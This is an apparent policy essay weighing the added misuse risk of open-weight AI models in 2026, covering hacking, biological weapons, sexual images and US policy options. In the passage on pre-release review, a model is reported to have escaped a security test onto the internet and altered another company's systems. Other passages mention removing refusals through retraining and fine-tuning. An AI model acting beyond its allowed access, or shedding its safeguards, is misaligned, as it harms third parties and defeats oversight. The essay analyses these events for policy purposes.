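The 2024 rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would pay to use them. Anthropic tried to give defenders that access in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

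Mozilla used the model on Firefox, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, a sealed-off process in which the browser runs code from websites. Fuzzers, the older tools that Kapoor and colleagues had cited as helping defenders, rarely find such flaws, and Mozilla reports that AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly. To exploit a sandbox escape, an attacker would still need a separate flaw to control the sandboxed process.

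Other defenders received help from OpenAI. In June, the security firm Trail of Bits had dozens of engineers work on open-source software with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidized access for defenders who lack resources.

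Defenders got better tools first, and some of them invested heavily. But finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Trail of Bits describes volunteer maintainers who were already stretched and now have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. Sabin (2026) reported in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that by the end of October, security teams faced a flood of attacks, new flaws and false alarms.

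PHP2Shell shows how quickly a head start can run out. Calif found the first flaw in August and PHP released patches on October 21, so preparing them took about two months of a lead that AISI had estimated at four to seven months. Every website owner then had to install the patches. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, officials from the United States to Japan told companies to patch or consider going offline, and Wikipedia shut down some services until it could update them.

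News of the flaw also leaked before the patch was ready. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the embargo on the fix broke more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had decided to ship repaired versions ahead of schedule, said that a researcher told his team on a Friday that something was coming in PHP. The team found the flaw itself that night. A skilled group may now be able to find a flaw from just a rumor that it exists and roughly where.

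Calif's account is a reason to moderate claims about the model. The firm used only generally available models and no special tools, and it thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Good researchers using GLM-5.3 might therefore have found the same flaw, though nobody has shown this.

### The balance between attack and defense

Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. An Epoch AI experiment published on October 29 gives the clearest reason to doubt this. Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish the code that fixes a flaw before they send the updated program to users. Anyone can read the change, work out the flaw, and attack people still using the old version.

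In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security patches for Firefox. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In one case, it built a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the vulnerable browser.

Closed models can do this too. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a similar experiment in which Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These results can't be used to rank the models because Anthropic counted patches and the Epoch team counted releases. However, Anthropic controls who can use Mythos Preview, and no one has that control over GLM-5.3.

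That difference weakens the 2024 argument that a closed developer can't tell a criminal's request from an engineer's. The argument still holds for filters that check only the request. But in 2026, closed developers also began to check who was asking, giving their best hacking models to vetted defenders first. Z.AI did the same with GLM-5.3, but only for about two weeks, until it published the weights and permanently ended the arrangement.

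GLM-5.3 was still weaker than closed models at turning flaws into attacks, the more dangerous part of the work. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, it scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%, according to eWeek. A model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them should suit defenders, who only need to find and repair them, but this advantage disappears when the repair reveals the flaw.

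Projects can partly remedy this by shipping a repair sooner after publishing it, or by hiding it until the update is ready, though the PHP leak shows how easily secrecy can fail. Browser makers can update most users automatically, but hospitals and small businesses with old servers can't update nearly as fast, and their systems make up much of what attackers can reach.

### Lambert's reassessment

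Nathan Lambert has helped build open models and has long defended them. A few weeks before the October disclosures, he argued that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month, had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that little had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He thought incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

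People had predicted much worse. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. Lambert treated these warnings as predictions that evidence could now refute.

On October 30, with the PHP flaws and the Binance theft in the news, Lambert (2026) revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stands by it but is "nervous about it". Lambert concedes that "fine" was too vague, and that people who had not expected turbulence would find it too mild for the expensive change now coming to the software industry. Lambert also gives more credit to those in AI safety who had described a new era of instability without predicting ruin. Lambert regards the strain on emergency responders as a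 sign that the system is working, and stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. An attacker using the Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get people to visit the website.

The original argument has a weakness that the October events neither confirm nor rule out. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who made repairs in that time. A quiet September after those repairs doesn't show what would have happened in April. The restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary may partly explain the calm.

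It is also uncertain whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting from Lee and Barry's October article instead gives March or April, around the time of the announcement. If the count should start from the release, the experiment that Lambert describes had not yet begun.

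The October disclosures are poor evidence against Lambert too, because defenders found the PHP flaws with closed models. In *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, Lake (2026) describes the month's incidents as a sign that AI has given attackers an edge. Even if it has, that would be an effect of AI in general. To blame open weights, investigators would have to show that attackers used them and could not have done as well with a closed service.

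The 2024 rating of low marginal risk for finding software flaws is out of date. It depended on a stable balance between attack and defense, but an open-weight model can now turn a published software patch into an attack for about $1,000. It also depended on defenders having better access, but that advantage lasts for months at a time and mainly helps those who can act quickly. It is still unclear how much harm open weights have added, because so few attacks can be traced to any model.

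### Biological weapons

The small experiments of early 2024 found no significant benefit from language models over the internet. The later test on beginners found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy, which supersedes the earlier result for questions answered at a computer. NTIA's flat statement that no current model helped more than the internet would be hard to defend today.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking tasks it was given, and none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. Participants in the 1918 influenza hackathon had needed a retrained Llama 2 to avoid refusals, but GLM-5.2 users apparently wouldn't need to retrain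 the model.

Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, but added information can still increase the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the groups attempting an attack could work out a plan from the internet, and that 1% could do the laboratory work. If the two abilities are independent, one group in 1,000 succeeds. If a model raises the first figure to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, four in 1,000 succeed, which is still a small share but four times as many.

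The true increase is probably smaller, because the abilities are not independent. People who can grow a virus can usually read the papers that describe how, so a model helps them less than it helps beginners. The increase could be larger if a model can guide a beginner through the laboratory work, for example by diagnosing a failed procedure from a description. A model's accuracy on written questions isn't enough to establish either point.

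A fourfold gain compared with using the internet also doesn't show what open weights add, because a closed service would give some of the same help. SaferAI's result suggests a real difference in refusals between GLM-5.2 and a well-guarded service, but it doesn't measure how much further anyone would get as a result.

The 2024 criticism that studies had not compared models with the internet is now much weaker, but the marginal risk of open weights for biological weapons is still unsettled. This uncertainty is more worrying than it was in 2024, when the models were weak.

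### Sexual images made without consent

Progress in language models has little bearing on the other 2024 assessment, which found that open image models added considerable risk. People make the harmful images with small models that nobody can withdraw from circulation, so the gap between open and closed frontier models hardly matters to this risk.

In 2026 the IWF reported a steep rise in AI-made images of child abuse, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' assessment. Some of the increase may come from people using better tools of every kind, but the harm grew after the models had spread, as the researchers had feared. This confirms their finding for images of children. The figures don't cover adults, though the reasoning behind the finding still holds for them.

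## Policy choices when the added risk is no longer small

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models and prepare to act. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors had rated the risk from bug-finding as low, but that rating has since become outdated. Governments could review models before release, require developers to widen access in stages, control exports, refuse to buy certain models, ban the most dangerous ones or strengthen society's defenses. Each measure fits a different finding about added risk, and most of them work poorly once the weights are public. The 2026 debate in Washington has been as much about China as about misuse.

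### Misuse and competition with China

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights and promised a supportive environment for open models, partly for strategic reasons. Özcan and colleagues note that the US government sees advanced open-weight models as having geostrategic value, because other countries may come to depend on whichever models they build on.

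A year later the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, and some officials considered restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports. Twenty-five companies and organizations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signers by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined within days.

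The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and repair faults. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Their reasoning resembles that of the Stanford and Princeton group, and three of the signers, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, had ties to authors of the group's 2024 paper. However, the letter contains no measurements. Waiting for demonstrated harm also goes further than the group, which warned that low risk today does not rule out higher risk later.

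Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In the reply, which Anthropic published, he describes two dangers. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone can download those models, because the worst one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is misuse and models that behave in unintended ways, and open weights may add to that risk whichever country they come from.

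Marginal risk applies only to the danger of criminal misuse. An analyst can estimate how many more attacks criminals will carry out after a model is released, but that estimate doesn't help decide whether American companies should depend on Chinese suppliers. A travel company commits no crime by running its customer service on Kimi, and a thief can use an American open-weight model just as well as a Chinese one. A policy can therefore reduce dependence on China without preventing any attacks.

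Both sides also have money at stake. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models.

### Review before release

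In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order giving the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. On August 4 the White House showed companies its framework for testing them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that participation is voluntary and open-weight models are exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, though officials might later review an open model if its abilities jumped.

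The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says its coverage was still unclear. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as applying to American companies' open models, but others assume it also applies to Chinese ones.

The exemption makes some sense if open models trail closed ones, because tests of closed models then give early warning. But a review is more useful for an open model, because its developer can't correct a mistake after release. The reported threshold is also a problem if "state-of-the-art" means close to the best model of the day, because an open model that always stayed five months behind would never meet it, however dangerous it became.

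MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives an example of the inconsistency. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, so the newer model would apparently not undergo a review that the older one might have faced.

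Some people consider such reviews pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, for instance through fine-tuning. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves before measuring the model's risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They could then compare that risk with the risk from a monitored closed service and from the best weights already available.

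A review before release needs less evidence of danger to justify it than the other restrictions do, because it may delay the release by only a few weeks. A review is justified if a model could plausibly add serious risk and nobody has measured that risk. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The industry proposals he welcomes would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, so a project like Marin would probably not face review yet.

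The main gap in US testing is foreign developers. The government can't make Moonshot or Z.AI wait for American testers, so test results may come too late to affect a release, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

### Tiered release

Tiered release means starting with limited access and publishing the weights last, if at all. Liang and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and *Beyond the Binary* also favors it.

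The case for delaying a release is strongest when a model would help attackers considerably now, but much less after defenders have had time to prepare. Hacking often fits, since a flaw is of little use once everyone has repaired it. But the delay has to be long enough for defenders to prepare. The two weeks that Z.AI planned for partner tests of GLM-5.3, for example, would have been too short even to prepare the PHP patches.

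If the danger won't fade in a few months, the developer should stop before the last tier. If modular training works at full scale, the developer may still be able to publish the model without the modules that hold dangerous abilities. Amodei's reply cites research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio.

Tiers also fail if somebody else publishes an equally capable model, or if a vetted user leaks the weights, as happened with LLaMA. An American company that holds back a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro will prevent very little misuse, but delaying the release of a model well ahead of every available open model could matter a great deal.

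### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of some closed models' weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The order could take effect only because Anthropic had kept the weights private.

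Applying such a rule to an open model before release would come close to banning open release, because the developer would have to check who each user was. According to an article in Just Security, that would destroy "the core of open access". The rule would also do little about misuse by people inside the United States. To justify it on grounds of misuse, officials would need evidence that foreign attackers could do much more harm with this model than with those they can already get, including Chinese ones. That is hard to show while the strongest open-weight model is Chinese.

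Competition is also an argument against such controls. Another Just Security article contends that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world toward Chinese models, because most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train their own. This may be right, but it doesn't reduce the harm an American release might do.

Chip controls take effect before a model exists. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He presents chip controls mainly as a way to preserve America's lead and says they would reduce misuse only indirectly. They could delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but they can't affect one already downloaded.

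Critics doubt that denying technology to rivals works at all. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that such denial keeps the United States ahead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims and paying more attention to the companies that give people access to models. These companies can at least see who their customers are.

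### Procurement bans

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it.

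The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they also want an American open-weight initiative and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the components in an AI product. The list would help buyers find Chinese models that other companies have adapted and renamed.

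A procurement ban protects the buyer, so to justify one, a government would need evidence that the model exposes its user to some harm, such as insecure code or costly dependence, and that the alternative is better. The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If so, it is difficult to establish the danger or rule it out.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if relations with China break down. It depends on the developer mainly for later versions and license terms. That dependence still matters. The chairmen cite new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. They also say that replacing an embedded model can take months.

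The chairmen also cite public reports that someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence against open weights than most of the year's other incidents, in which investigators named closed models or no model. But DeepSeek also offers its models through its own service, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

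A procurement ban would not have helped those banks, because the attacker was the one using the model. Amodei made the same point in July, writing that bad actors are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Promoting American alternatives could even increase misuse. The chairmen want a strong American open-weight model, and a bill that advanced in September would promote such models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An American model that surpassed the Chinese ones would reduce dependence on China, but it would also be the best free model available to criminals.

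### A ban above a capability level

MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a category but argues that safety reviews need a penalty to be effective. MacCarthy would have the government outlaw any model, open or closed, that failed its safety review. The government could then order Hugging Face to remove the model's weights and order cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to run it.

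A ban on an open model can reduce its use without ending it, because driving the model underground would make it less attractive to ordinary users. The usual objection is that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the innocent. The comparison has limits, because people can copy a file, but not a gun, for almost nothing. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which offenders were still using two years after its release, is a closer parallel.

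Stable Diffusion runs on a laptop, but most criminals would have to rent hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3, so pressure on cloud companies could deter some of them. This deterrent would weaken as smaller models acquired the same abilities. It also depends on foreign hosts, which MacCarthy concedes American law can't easily reach. The proposed remedy is cooperation with China, with access to the American market as leverage.

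A ban also takes the model away from defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used open models to investigate July's intrusion. Before imposing one, officials would therefore need strong evidence that the total danger was unacceptable, that this model added substantially to it, and that defenders would lose more from the release than they gained.

### Stronger defenses

Defenses work whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a closed one, and governments can still build them after a model's release. They are therefore worth funding under almost any estimate of marginal risk. The House chairmen, who want to restrict Chinese models, gave more pages to recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses than to any other group of recommendations.

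The Stanford and Princeton group had emphasized defenses from the start. In 2023 it advised screening buyers of synthetic DNA, and two of the six steps in the 2024 framework dealt with defenses. At that point, good defenses were mainly a reason to think that open models added little risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gave defenses a larger role when they announced their nonprofit, STABL, in November 2026. They now call resilience "the most neglected component" of protection against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want protections that go beyond aligning the models or limiting who has them.

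This position now depends on a prediction that restrictions won't keep capable models scarce, and no longer on the added risk being small. If such models will be available anyway, society needs better defenses even when the danger is great. The prediction is plausible given the Chinese releases, but an international agreement could change that. Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing change can gain valuable time, though they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake.

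Stanford researchers may not all share this view. Percy Liang chose to publish Marin's models, but they are well below the frontier, so that decision doesn't show whether he would publish one that could help someone make a pandemic virus. Bommasani and Klyman co-wrote the August 2026 review that called the added risk of open weights unclear.

Resilience has a weakness that follows from Kapoor and colleagues' own argument that people and organizations change more slowly than AI does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already observed that AI spreads slowly in fields where errors are dangerous, partly because it is hard to test a model for every situation. Hospitals and water companies will be slow to adopt AI defenses for the same reasons, while attackers can be less careful.

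Suppose defenders start work as soon as a dangerous closed model appears, and an open-weight model matches it five months later. The times in the table are invented.

| Defense | Time needed | Months exposed after open release | Months exposed if release comes three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic browser update | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing old hospital software | 18 months | 13 | 10 |
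| Vaccinating people against a new virus | 36 months | 31 | 28 |

A longer delay does not help the browser, which is already safe. It helps the hospital somewhat, if the hospital uses the time. Three months makes little difference for the virus.

Amodei's reply to the open letter focuses on this last case. He worries that capable models could help people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defense would take years even at best. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. He therefore rejects the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants models tested before release to settle the question.

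If an attacker needs synthetic DNA, however, a supplier that screens its customers may stop the attack much sooner than a vaccine could. The disagreement then depends partly on whether someone could make the virus without using a supplier that screens. If so, the 2023 advice to control materials would fail where failure would do the most harm, and withholding the weights of a model with that ability would be justified even if nobody had yet misused one. The restriction would have to be in place in both China and the United States before the first such release.
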